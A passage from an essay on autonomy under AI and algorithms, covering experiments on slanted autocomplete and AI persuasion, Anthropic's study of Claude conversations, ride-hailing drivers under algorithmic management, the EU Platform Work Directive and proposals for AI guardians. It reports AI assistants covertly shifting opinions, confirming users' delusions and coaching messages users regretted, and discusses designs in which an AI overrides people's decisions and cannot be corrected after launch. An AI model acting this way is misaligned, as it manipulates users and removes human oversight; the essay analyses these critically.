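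In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those who had written with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of unaided writers. Few people noticed the assistant's bias. Its suggestions were called unbalanced by 10 per cent of those who already agreed with it and 30 per cent of those it contradicted. More than half of those it contradicted found it balanced and reasonable, and only about 20 per cent thought it had influenced their argument.

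Chomsky's distinction between persuading people and controlling them helps show what is troubling here. People can check an argument for gaps. If the assistant's arguments had gradually persuaded people, their writing should have drifted towards its view as they went on, but it was slanted from the first sentence. Jakesch and his colleagues conclude that the influence was at least partly subconscious, though they could not establish how it worked. They deliberately gave the assistant a strong slant to learn what such a tool could do, so an ordinary product might have a smaller effect.

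Sterling Williams-Ceci, working with Jakesch and others, published two further experiments in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 1,485 people in the first experiment wrote about standardised tests in schools. Those with a slanted assistant ended up nearly half a point closer, on a five-point scale, to the position it promoted than people who wrote alone. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of its suggestions. Another group read a list of the same arguments before writing, and their opinions moved less. The arguments alone therefore cannot account for the whole effect, although people may also read a list less attentively than text that interrupts their writing.

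The second experiment fixed a weakness of the earlier work by asking 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, votes for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People with slanted assistants moved towards the assistant's position, while people without one did not. The researchers warned some participants about the slant beforehand and told others straight afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. Roughly three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Nobody knows yet how long the change lasts, or whether it builds up in someone who writes this way every day.

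Warnings do work in some settings. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, gave people a medical task and an AI that sometimes recommended the wrong answer. People followed fewer of its mistakes and picked up less of its bias when the researchers told them how often it was wrong instead of how often it was right. Warnings may work better here because a medical recommendation can be incorrect, so a doubtful reader knows what to look for. An AI's suggested ending to a sentence about the death penalty may be true and reasonable, and still lead the writer away from what she was about to say. Mor Naaman, one of Williams-Ceci's co-authors, told Science News that he now writes down his own thoughts before he uses AI.

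### An opponent that out-argues champions

AI systems have become very good at open persuasion, even though it seems easier to resist because people know that somebody wants to change their minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The figures show how much further their opinions moved than those of people who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

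| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had voted on which policies to argue about, spent about eight paid hours on research, and could win up to £1,000. None of the 275 human persuaders reliably did better than the AI. Among participants who began by opposing the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group.

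The debaters also didn't learn much from the machine that had beaten them. They spent eight hours practising against it and reviewing their old conversations to see how it would have replied at each point. Afterwards they made 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could have been chance. Go professionals have had years to study with their programs, so longer training might achieve more.

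The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. A debater took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word message, whereas the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI had been instructed to persuade by providing information, which by Chomsky's standard is the respectable kind of influence. But a reader who receives more than five times as many words as a debater would send has little time to check each claim, and that makes the influence much less respectable.

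These were short text chats between strangers, and the main experiments measured opinion immediately afterwards. But in a separate test with real money, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate to Save the Children. Ruth's guardian could be as persuasive, and it would have years in which to raise the subject of Lisbon.

The same skill could free people from mistaken beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies in which chatbots talked people out of conspiracy theories, and others in which chatbots talked people into them. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT spent three rounds trying to move people from an economic misconception to the view that academic economists share. Its instructions forbade it to deceive them or make up evidence. It was less persuasive when people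 saw it as politically biased. Suspicion can therefore protect people from a slanted chatbot, but it can also make them harder to correct when the chatbot is right.

The people who most need a correction may be the least willing to accept it. *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* found that people who distrust AI see an AI fact-checker as more biased. People who heard that a fact-checker was more accurate saw it as less biased, but this effect was strongest among those who already trusted AI.

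A person who drops a false belief for good reasons after talking with ChatGPT has shown flexibility of thought, but she has not necessarily become more flexible. In the experiments on economics and on British policy, the AI argued for a predetermined conclusion. There would be better evidence that an assistant widens thought if it set out the strongest case on each side and people were then better at judging the next dispute without it.

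### What people hand over to Claude

In all these experiments, researchers chose the topic and arranged the help. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines what people do when they choose for themselves, using 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, the chatbot service of the AI company Anthropic. The paper looks for three ways a conversation could leave someone less able to run their own life, and illustrates them with the example of a woman deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest.

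- *Reality distortion.* The AI leads her to believe that the forest is degraded scrubland, when it is home to endangered species.
- *Value judgement distortion.* She has the facts right, but the AI presses her, without her noticing, into the view that economic needs should come before nature.
- *Action distortion.* She knows the forest and wants to save it, but has no time, so she asks the AI to write her comment to the planners. The comment does not express what she thinks.

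Anthropic used its own models to grade the 1.5 million conversations because there were too many for a person to read and the users had a claim to privacy. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. Its grades were within one step of a human grader's more than 95 per cent of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-step scale. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

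The grades measure potential, so a conversation counts as severe if, for example, the AI confirms a delusion or the user hands over decisions in many parts of life, whether or not harm follows. Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, about one in 1,300. The severe rates for the other two kinds were lower, but still above one in 10,000. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

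The risk depends heavily on the subject. Software development made up about 40 per cent of use, and fewer than 1 per cent of those conversations had moderate or severe potential of any kind. The figure was about 8 per cent for relationships and lifestyle, and about 5 per cent for health and for society and culture. People therefore run the greatest risk of losing their own judgement on subjects where they have no outside measure of whether they were wrong.

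The AI agreed with what people already believed more often than it invented falsehoods, which was rare. Some users said their families or intelligence agencies were watching them. The AI answered with words like "CONFIRMED", and the stories then grew more elaborate. In other conversations, people asked repeatedly whether they were in the wrong, and the AI called their partners toxic or narcissistic and told the users to leave. Others had it write their messages to someone they were courting, with emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before replying. They sent the messages almost unchanged and came back to ask what to say next.

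Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had followed. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of it. In 0.018 per cent, users had acted against their own values. In one group of about 50 such cases, according to its summary, users sent lovers, relatives and former partners messages that the AI had written or coached, and regretted it. They said things like "it wasn't me", or that they should have trusted their own intuition. These rates are probably too low, since someone who regrets a message may never return to tell the chatbot. The researchers found no case in which a user had demonstrably taken on a value judgement that was not their own, but this harm is the hardest to detect because people who have absorbed someone else's values will usually defend them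 as their own.

### Why a thumbs-up is weak evidence

Claude's users can rate a reply with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues graded more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation.

Approval stayed above average even when users had apparently come to believe something false, but fell well below average when they had acted or judged against their own values. The drop is partly a product of the method, because such cases were identified mainly by users' expressions of regret, and regretful users give low ratings. Together, the results still suggest that approval falls when people notice what has happened to them, and that most people who have adopted a false belief do not notice. The participants in the autocomplete experiments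 also did not notice what had happened to them.

The gap matters because companies use people's preferences to train their assistants. A common method trains a second model, called a preference model, to predict which of several replies people will prefer, then trains the assistant to write replies that this model scores highly. If people like replies that weaken their judgement, the assistant could learn to give more such replies without anybody intending it. In Skinner's terms, users' preferences would reinforce the assistant's flattery, which would in turn reinforce their coming back.

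Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 artificial conversations designed to lead an AI to take over a user's judgement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and a standard preference model selected the reply it scored highest from larger and larger samples of them. The share of harmful replies among those selected changed little as the samples grew. So this preference model did not strongly favour such replies, as users' ratings suggest users do, but it did little to discourage them.

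In the conversations that users rated, moderate and severe potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, though it stayed below 10 per cent. This was partly because people brought more personal problems to Claude, but the rates also rose within the riskiest subjects. Anthropic had released two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, shortly before the increase, but a new model would be expected to cause a sudden jump, and the increase took months. Users may have grown more willing to confide in a chatbot. It is also possible that they complained less about simple errors as the models improved, which would make troubled conversations a larger share of those rated. The paper does not establish any of these possible causes.

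All the data come from Anthropic, which employs two of the four authors and used its own models to grade conversations with its own product. Other chatbots behave differently and attract different users, so the rates may not apply to them. The study also assesses each conversation separately. If someone asks the chatbot to make one small decision every morning for a year, each conversation may look harmless on its own.

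### When deferring costs nothing

Sharma and colleagues state that losing a skill is not in itself disempowering. Most people can no longer navigate by the stars, but they can go wherever they want with satellite navigation. Deferring to someone else is not disempowering in itself either. Children sensibly defer to their parents, patients to their doctors, and some adults choose relationships in which the other person decides. On this account, deference does harm only when it leaves people with false beliefs or with judgements that do not reflect their values, or leads them to act against those values.

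With that sensible limit, the charge doesn't apply to most of what people do with chatbots. A man who has Claude draft a complaint to his landlord, reads it through and agrees with every line has lost nothing he cares about. But the account deliberately measures how things turn out for a person, not her capacities, such as flexibility of thought. Someone could lose much of that flexibility without the loss showing up in the figures, provided the chatbot's advice kept suiting her. The account also measures only whether a person sees clearly and acts on her values within her situation, whatever that situation is. A prisoner can pass that test, and so could Ruth if her guardian always told her the truth and never pressed her, even though the guardian could still cancel her ticket.

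People need to know which part of a judgement was theirs if they are to notice a fading skill. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* compared students who used ChatGPT freely with students who also did a reflection exercise. The free users tended more to explain their results in self-flattering ways, scoring 0.42 on an index of this bias against 0.21 for the others. A student who credits her right answers to her own ability and blames the AI for her wrong ones will find it hard to tell whether she could manage alone.

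People often find out what they are sorry for by working out how to apologize. Someone who has let a chatbot word her apologies for five years may have approved of every one. She will discover what she has lost only when it suggests an apology she doesn't mean and she has to write her own.

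## Ride-hailing drivers who choose constantly under an algorithm

The software that runs a ride-hailing company such as Uber or Lyft has more power over its drivers than a chatbot has over people who use it to write apologies, because it can cut off the drivers' income. It does most of a human boss's job, including hiring drivers, giving them work, rating them and firing them, which researchers call algorithmic management. In Knowledge at Wharton's *How Algorithmic Management Is Changing Gig Work*, Lindsey Cameron, who teaches management at the Wharton School, recalls driving part-time for Uber for three years without ever speaking to an Uber employee. She didn't love driving, but many of the drivers she interviewed liked it, partly, she thinks, because it gave them a feeling of choice.

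### What the app decides

Suppose Amina drives in Washington most evenings. The software matches her with a passenger within seconds and directs her block by block, as Cameron describes in *“Making Out” While Driving*. Fares rise and fall with demand. When she is about to stop, she may get a message saying that ten more minutes would bring her earnings up to yesterday's. Passengers rate her, and the company records how many offers she accepts and trips she cancels. It can end her access to the app, which the industry calls deactivation, without anyone at the company ever meeting her.

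Amina can refuse some of this direction, and she can see only part of how it works. The details differ between companies and cities, but her position is roughly this:

| How the platform directs her | What she can see | Whether she can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | The ride on offer, but not why she got it | Yes, within seconds, though the company records refusals |
| Pricing | Her pay, but not the rule behind it | Only by turning down the ride |
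| Prompts | The message | Yes |
| Bonuses | The target and the reward | Yes, if she can do without the money |
| Ratings | Her score | No |
| Deactivation | The loss of her account, and perhaps a reason | No, though she can ask the company to reverse it |

Drivers most need to understand their pay. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Game Behind the Gig Economy*, the legal scholar Veena Dubal found that drivers had expected a predictable hourly wage but got pay that changed minute by minute under rules they couldn't see. She calls this "algorithmic wage discrimination". In February 2024 Lyft began to guarantee drivers a minimum share of what passengers pay and to tell them more about their earnings from each ride. But Lyft chose to do this, and its drivers would have had little say if it had decided otherwise.

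The right to refuse a ride is also less useful to some drivers than to others. A driver who is behind on the rent can't ignore a bonus as easily as one with a day job. In *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections*, Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that gig workers in several countries told researchers that bonuses and ratings had pushed them to accept unsafe orders.

### A dozen rides and a hundred decisions

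Cameron's *The Making of the “Good Bad” Job* (2024) draws on seven years of qualitative research in ride-hailing. She worked as a driver and interviewed others, some of them repeatedly. *When Your Boss is a Computer Program* describes an earlier stage of the research, when she had interviewed 100 drivers and followed them over three years.

Cameron says in the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight* that a driver might complete only a dozen rides in a typical shift but interact with the algorithm more than a hundred times. The software can manage the job because it cuts the work into very small pieces, many of which leave the driver something to decide. Amina has to accept or decline the ride. She can follow the company's directions or another app's, talk to the passenger or keep quiet, and rate him afterwards or not. Cameron insists that these small choices are real.

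Drivers used these choices in opposite ways. Some followed the prompts closely, hoping to benefit. Others manipulated the system's inputs by turning the app on and off, faking their location or declining several rides in a row. On the day before Thanksgiving, one man in a college town parked outside the dormitories and kept declining airport trips until he got one for $160 instead of the usual $40. Both groups saw themselves as skilfully making the system work for them.

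Cameron argues that both kinds of behaviour produced consent, a term she uses in the sociologist's sense to mean active and enthusiastic effort that serves the managers' interests. A person can consent in this sense without anyone asking her permission. The man outside the dormitories beat the algorithm, but he also stayed available for work on one of the busiest days of the year, as the company wanted.

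The idea comes from the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who worked among machine operators in a factory. He called the early nineteenth-century workplace despotic, because employers relied on close supervision, strict discipline and the fear of unemployment. *Thinking with and beyond Michael Burawoy* (2026) recounts that after the Second World War, managers depended more on consent and kept coercion in the background. Burawoy's fellow operators turned their quotas into a game they called "making out". They asked one another how it was going, and the winners strutted around the floor. Nobody forced them to play, but the game kept production up.

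Drivers play these games mostly alone. In Cameron's study, some tried to win high ratings by giving passengers small gifts and extra service, and the app kept score for them. Others tried to earn as much as possible per hour of driving. They kept conversations short and built their own tools to track their pay because the app didn't track it accurately enough. Drivers chasing ratings tended to feel friendly towards the work, while those chasing hourly earnings were more adversarial, but both games kept them driving.

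### Do small choices produce consent?

A "good bad job", in Cameron's phrase, has attractions that hide its problems. Drivers may earn less than the minimum wage or have too little insurance while waiting for a ride. If Amina spends the evening deciding which offers to take, she can keep her mind busy without ever asking who sets the fares. That would make her thinking less flexible, but only slightly, since nothing prevents her from asking.

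The interviews are good evidence that many drivers enjoy choosing, but weaker evidence that choosing keeps them at work. Many drivers quit within months, so a researcher who follows drivers for years hears disproportionately from those who can stand the job. The drivers also had poor alternatives, which could have kept them in the job however many decisions it involved. Cameron's drivers compared ride-hailing with work in warehouses, petrol stations and catering, and some were immigrants whose qualifications American employers didn't recognise.

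Later work supports part of her explanation. Based on interviews and surveys of 64 ride-hailing drivers, Cameron and Jeroen Meuris (2026) predicted that people with fluctuating pay would be more likely to quit if they felt little control over it. The prediction held when they tested it on 711 lorry drivers at an American company. A feeling of control seems to help people put up with uncertain pay, at least among lorry drivers.

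Not all drivers feel this way. *From Autonomy to Alienation* (2026) draws on interviews with 31 male drivers in India, who said the work stripped them of dignity despite promises that they would be their own bosses. Similar software can evidently leave drivers content in some places and humiliated in others.

It is also hard to see what would count as refusal under the theory, since drivers who obey the app and drivers who trick it both count as consenting. Cameron could answer that drivers refuse by quitting, suing the company or organising a strike. The theory would then predict that drivers with many small choices do these things less often than similar drivers with few. A long study of drivers who all work under much the same system can't test that prediction.

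Frazier would have admired how the platforms use rewards to get people to work. But drivers start using the app as adults who have had other jobs and haven't been trained to want only what it offers, and many see its faults clearly.

### Tricks that need a gullible boss

Mareike Möhlmann and Lior Zalmanson (2017), in *Hands on the Wheel*, studied how Uber drivers in London and New York tried to regain some autonomy. The drivers guessed at how the software worked, resisted its instructions, manipulated it and switched to rival apps. Some agreed online to log off at the same time so that an apparent shortage of cars would push up fares.

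Inventing such tricks takes imagination and flexible thinking, and drivers who invent them together have gone beyond the choices on the screen. They sometimes gain money that the company had not meant to give them. The drivers still gain even though, as Cameron points out, the company also benefits from keeping them online.

But the tricks work because the algorithm is easy to fool. It treated a driver declining rides outside a dormitory as a sign that it had to offer more. A superintelligence would probably know that he was available, wanted to go to the airport and would have accepted $60. Ruth could not win better terms by fooling her guardian, unless it chose to let her think she had. The drivers' resistance therefore gives little reason to expect that people could keep some freedom by outwitting a much stronger mind.

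### The freedom to go home

Amina can stop work at nine o'clock without anyone's permission because her son has a fever. Many jobs open to her would not allow that. In a survey that Uber commissioned, most drivers gave control over their schedule as a major reason for driving (Jonathan Hall and Alan Krueger, *An Analysis of the Labor Market for Uber's Driver-Partners in the United States*, 2018).

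What people do is better evidence than what they say in a survey. In *The Value of Flexible Work*, Keith Chen and colleagues (2019) used drivers' hours and hourly earnings to estimate the lowest pay for which each would have worked at a given time. That minimum varied a great deal from hour to hour. Because drivers could work when it was low and stay at home when it was high, their gains above the minimum were more than twice what they would have been in a less flexible job. People who had worked for Uber co-wrote both papers, but the result fits what drivers told Cameron and is plausible for anyone with a sick child or a second job.

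Drivers have options that people in ordinary jobs lack, but how many depends on how much they earn per hour. A survey of more than 1,000 food couriers in Paris and Bordeaux, cited by Human Rights Watch, found that they worked an average of 63 hours a week and earned less than €4 an hour after expenses. Couriers earning that little can choose their hours, but they need to work nearly all the hours available to them. Gig workers elsewhere reported spending 30 to 50 per cent of their working time waiting unpaid for orders.

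*Freedom under algorithms* (2025) argues that algorithmic management also threatens free choice because workers can no longer reasonably foresee the consequences of their choices. If Amina declines a ride, she may get a better one, or she may wait for half an hour and never learn whether declining had anything to do with it. She may make a hundred such decisions in an evening, but they give her much less control than one would expect from that many choices.

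### Three days without an account

One rainy evening, Cameron sat in her car near Dupont Circle in Washington for three hours without getting a ride, while other drivers picked people up nearby. She texted the company, which assured her that she was logged on. The next day it apologised for a fault in the system. The platform also suspended one of the drivers she interviewed over something he had supposedly said to a woman. The suspension lasted three days, and he could not pay a utility bill. The platform then told him that the system had confused him with another driver.

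Both stories end with an apology, and neither suggests malice, but they show how little either person could do. Because the company could suspend that driver at will, it would have dominated him by Pettit's definition even if the software had never made the mistake. Santoni de Sio, in *Human Freedom in the Age of AI*, treats "algorithmic domination" as a problem for workers' freedom in particular, and Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, explains where this kind of power comes from.

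Maas divides people into those who shape an AI system, by building or deploying it, and those whom it affects. She traces the shapers' power to three sources: they make the decisions, the systems are often so opaque that nobody has to answer for a particular result, and society strengthens the shapers while making it harder for everyone else to challenge them. She writes mainly about fields such as healthcare and public administration, but her account fits ride-hailing well. The company sets the fares, Amina can't find out how, and companies usually classify drivers as self-employed, which denies them many of the rights that employees could use against a bad boss.

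Some philosophers think algorithms could reduce domination. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) sets out Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram's argument that an algorithm has no will of its own and so can't be anyone's master. An algorithm also leaves officials less discretion and isn't affected by hunger, pride or a bad mood. This has some force for drivers like Amina, who don't have to flatter the app to earn a living. A taxi dispatcher may keep the best fares for his friends, and a driver he dislikes may have to flatter him.

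However, Sparks and Jayaram add the condition that people subject to an algorithm must be able to influence those who run it. Otherwise it will just impose its makers' will. Amina has no such influence. The company wrote the rules to make money and can change them at any time. If she has a master, it is the company. It replaced the dispatcher with software, and his power now belongs to people in an office she will never visit.

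She can leave, though, which puts a real limit on the platform's power over her. A driver with savings and two rival apps on her phone has much less to fear than one who bought a car on credit to do this work. Ruth can't go anywhere beyond her guardian's reach. Her guardian also wants her life to go well, whereas the company behind the platform wants to sell rides. The low pay and the pressure to keep driving may come from that commercial motive, so they are poor evidence of how a friendly AI would treat people. The driver's three days without an account are better evidence, because even a well-meaning system can make a mistake, and the person it harms needs a way to get it corrected.

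### A right to a human answer

The European Union has tried to provide one with its Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), which requires member states to pass laws that protect people who work through apps. Platforms have to tell workers about the automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about them, and may not let an algorithm fire anyone. Workers can demand an explanation of significant decisions, have a human review them, and contest them. The European Commission stressed these rights again when the deadline for passing the laws arrived, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*.

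If the driver who lost his account for three days had been working under such a law, he could have asked what he was accused of saying and to whom. A person looking at the file would probably have noticed that the complaint was about someone else.

The directive also bars platforms from processing data about a worker's emotional or psychological state or private conversations, and from collecting data while the worker is off duty, as Crowell & Moring's *New EU Directive Impacting Digital Platforms And Individuals Working For Them* (2025) explains. These limits could protect autonomy as well as privacy, because a platform can't time its prompts for evenings when Amina is anxious about money if it has no way to detect her anxiety.

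Under its other main provision, the law will presume that someone is an employee if the facts show that a platform directs and controls her work, and the platform will have to prove otherwise. The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) notes that a carefully worded self-employment contract will count for little if the app in effect manages the person. The Commission estimated that platforms wrongly classify about one in five of their workers in the EU as self-employed.

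Only four member states, Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, wrote all this into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had put parts of the directive into law, and about ten other states had finished consultations or published plans. In late November, eight governments, including Germany's, had not published a draft. The Commission can now take late states to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine them.

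Some countries are not as far behind as this suggests. Littler's *EU Platform Work Directive* notes that Spain and Belgium had already introduced their own presumptions of employment, in 2021 and 2023. Poland has no law yet, but its draft goes beyond the directive's minimum. According to The Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026), the draft would let labour inspectors start a reclassification themselves, so a driver would not have to challenge the company alone.

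It is too early to know how well the new rights work. Maas gives a reason to expect less from explanations than from the other rights, since people who understand a decision may still be unable to change it. If a platform tells Amina exactly how it calculates her fares, she can plan her evenings better, but the platform still sets the fares. The directive requires companies to consult workers' representatives before making substantial changes to these systems, but it doesn't give the representatives a veto. The first human to review a decision will usually work for the company that made it, so much depends on whether drivers can afford to go to court.

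Drivers may also lose some of the freedom they value most if they become employees. The law can make Amina an employee without giving her fixed shifts, but a company that has to pay for her waiting time will want some say over when she waits. Whether she would be freer overall depends on how much she needs the guaranteed wage and how often her son is ill.

Human review suits the mistakes that platforms make now, because an ordinary person can usually recognise them. If Ruth's guardian cancelled her year in Lisbon because it predicted she would be lonely, a reviewer could check that it hadn't confused her with someone else and had read her letters correctly. But he could not make the prediction himself, and he would find it very hard to overrule a guardian that had been right about such things for six years.

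## Proposals for an AI guardian with limited authority

Ruth would have less need of a human reviewer if her guardian had no power over her travel plans. Several writers have described AIs that would hold some power over people but otherwise leave them as free as possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed one in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) and another in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a third in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). Tony Rost's preprint *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* (2026) describes the narrowest version to test the idea, and doesn't recommend building it.

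| Design | What the AI may do | Who sets its limits | Whether people can revise or end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sysop | Run the solar system's matter like an operating system and block coercion | The AI, reasoning from its moral principles | No procedure for either |
| Extrapolated volition | Whatever people's idealised wishes agree on | The AI's prediction of those wishes | People can stop it before the final launch; after that, their predicted wishes decide |
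| AI Nanny | Watch everyone, command robots, and block dangerous technology | Its builders, who fix its goals | People can suggest that it has misread its goals; it hands over to another AI within 200 years |
| Catastrophe prevention only | Act in one domain, such as threats to human survival | A constitution | Human institutions can suspend or dissolve it, and must renew its authority regularly |

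### An operating system for the solar system

In 2001 Yudkowsky thought a friendly superintelligence would probably become a "Sysop", an operating system for all the matter in the solar system. He was thinking of Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, where most people have given up their bodies and live as software in communities called polises. Yudkowsky doubted that the polises would stay at peace, because if each had its own superintelligence and people kept founding new ones, sooner or later one would be an aggressor. If the polises had perfect defences, nobody could rescue people whose rulers tortured them. A single AI underneath all the polises could prevent both the attacks and the torture.

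On most days, people would hardly notice the Sysop, the AI guardian. They could do anything they liked with the matter they owned, but if someone tried to turn theirs into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, the command would fail with an error message. Everyone alive could either become software and receive an equal share of the solar system, or stay on Earth. Anyone who created a new person might have to give that person enough matter to live on, so that people couldn't become poor by making too many copies of themselves.

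These are generous limits, but the AI would set them. Yudkowsky held that the AI, rather than its programmers, should also decide whether there would be a Sysop at all, based on its principles and the facts. It would drop the idea if the dangers turned out to be imaginary. He treated the objection that no single entity can be trusted with power as a factual claim for the AI to check. He thought that humans abuse power because evolution gave them the tendency, and that a designed mind need not share it. If he was wrong, however, an untrustworthy machine would be checking the claim, and people would have no way to remove it.

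### What people would want if they knew more

By 2004 Yudkowsky wanted the AI to start from the question of what people want. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. If a friend hands him box A, she respects his decision but frustrates what Yudkowsky calls his *volition*. She could instead tell him where the diamond is, quietly move it into box A, or destroy box A. All three might get him the diamond, but only the first lets him make an informed choice.

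Coherent extrapolated volition applies this idea to all of humanity. The AI would predict what people would want by going through roughly these steps:

1. *Model each person.* The AI builds a model of each living person's mind, detailed enough to predict her wishes but, if possible, not so detailed that the model is itself conscious.
2. *Add knowledge.* It works out what she would want if she knew the relevant facts, such as which box holds the diamond.
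3. *Add thought.* It gives the modelled person more time and intelligence. Someone with an elaborate plan for reaching a banana might find a much simpler one after another week.
4. *Apply her own ideals.* Fred says he wants to kill Steve to protect others, but he really hates Steve, and he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so the AI doesn't count it as part of his volition.
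5. *Let people grow up together.* The modelled people argue with and influence one another, as real people would.
6. *Look for agreement.* The AI acts where the predicted wishes agree, and leaves options open where they scatter. A strong, settled wish of 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak and confused wish of 60 per cent.
7. *Question the procedure.* The AI asks whether people would want it to extrapolate their wishes in this way, and rewrites or replaces itself if they would not.

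Yudkowsky had meant the detailed rules for weighing agreement to be fixed from the start, but while finishing the essay he decided that a strong enough agreement should be able to replace them. He meant the procedure only to find out what people would like next, which might be a constitution, a different superintelligence or no AI at all.

The programmers could switch the AI off before its final launch but could not steer it. They might also appoint a "Last Judge" to approve or reject the predicted outcome. Yudkowsky worried that even a broad-minded judge would reject a good future, just as Americans of 1800 would have recoiled from the America of 2000. After the launch, neither the judge nor the programmers would have any special power.

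### When the idealised self overrules the actual one

Yudkowsky hoped to build a machine that really would know what a person's higher self would want. Berlin had feared rulers who claimed such knowledge, and Yudkowsky also saw the danger of letting humans act on such claims. In his example, if Fred has heard his friend's argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people predict one another badly and are too fond of meddling. He thought a superintelligence needed a different rule, since a genie that warned Fred that his wish was dangerous, but granted it when he insisted, would not be helping him.

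Yudkowsky measured the distance between a person and their idealised self by how hard it would be to explain the idealised self's wish to the person. At a short distance, Ruth would agree as soon as she heard the reason. At a medium distance, she would need long education and argument before the wish seemed obvious. At a long distance, she would find it incomprehensible.

Suppose the guardian predicts that a wiser Ruth would not go to Lisbon. If the reason is that the flat she has rented doesn't exist, the guardian can tell her and she will change her plans. It needs to cancel her ticket only if there is no time to explain. Overruling her therefore matters mostly when the wiser Ruth is very different from the present one, which is also when she has the least reason to accept the wiser Ruth's wish as her own. The forum post *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer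 who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to solve a puzzle about a mathematical game. Even if enough education would turn the hunter-gatherer into the computer scientist, the computer scientist's wishes are a poor guide to how anyone should treat the hunter-gatherer now.

Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI would need much stronger evidence to push people towards something than to stop them from doing something they would regret. For example, if people's distant future selves would probably love cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand, the AI shouldn't fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it might stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. This rule protects Ruth from having a new life forced on her, but it doesn't help her get to Lisbon, because cancelling her ticket counts as stopping her.

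The extrapolation would also include people's wish to run their own lives, and if that wish survived, the AI would step back. Berlin's despots never offered this, but the choice would belong to people's idealised selves rather than to actual people. Yudkowsky expected direct voting to take over once people were wise enough that their decisions matched their volitions. Until then, their actual decisions would carry some weight. But the AI could override them if it predicted that people's future selves would be horrified, so a vote couldn't correct an AI whose predictions were wrong.

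He also guessed that the AI would hurt people by arguing with them or showing its reasoning, because they should invent their own philosophies. He denied that the AI would have any moral authority and felt no duty to agree with it. Withholding its reasoning might keep people's thinking flexible, but it would also deprive them of the reasons they need to contest a decision.

The procedure also doesn't guarantee any rights. Yudkowsky admitted that an idealised majority might be selfish and vote to exclude everyone else. He still refused to write in a bill of rights, because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong. *Position* (2026) would instead fix a few constraints, including honesty and predictable rules, that even humanity's idealised wishes could not override. Yudkowsky's AI would carry out a kindly deception if idealised people approved of it, but an AI with these constraints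 would not, so Ruth could at least believe what her guardian told her. But somebody has to choose the constraints, and *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that if an AI's values coerce people, the main coercer is whoever defined those values.

People's idealised wishes may also differ. *Positive Alignment* (2026) doesn't assume that human flourishing leads to a single coherent endpoint, and *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) finds the idea of a shared extrapolated volition not very useful. Disagreement would leave the AI with little to act on, making it less useful but also less intrusive. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives not wanting to be turned into paperclips as an example of something nearly everyone might agree on.

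### An AI that polices people's values

Price and Vold distinguish the problem of telling an AI what to aim for from the problem of what life would be like if it succeeded. Extrapolated volition addresses the first. Success could change even ordinary behaviour, because an AI with better morals than ours might stop people from favouring their own group. Suppose Ruth has one summer job to offer at a nursery and gives it to her nephew, although a stranger is better qualified. She has been a little unfair, but most people would rather live with that than with an AI that vets every job offer.

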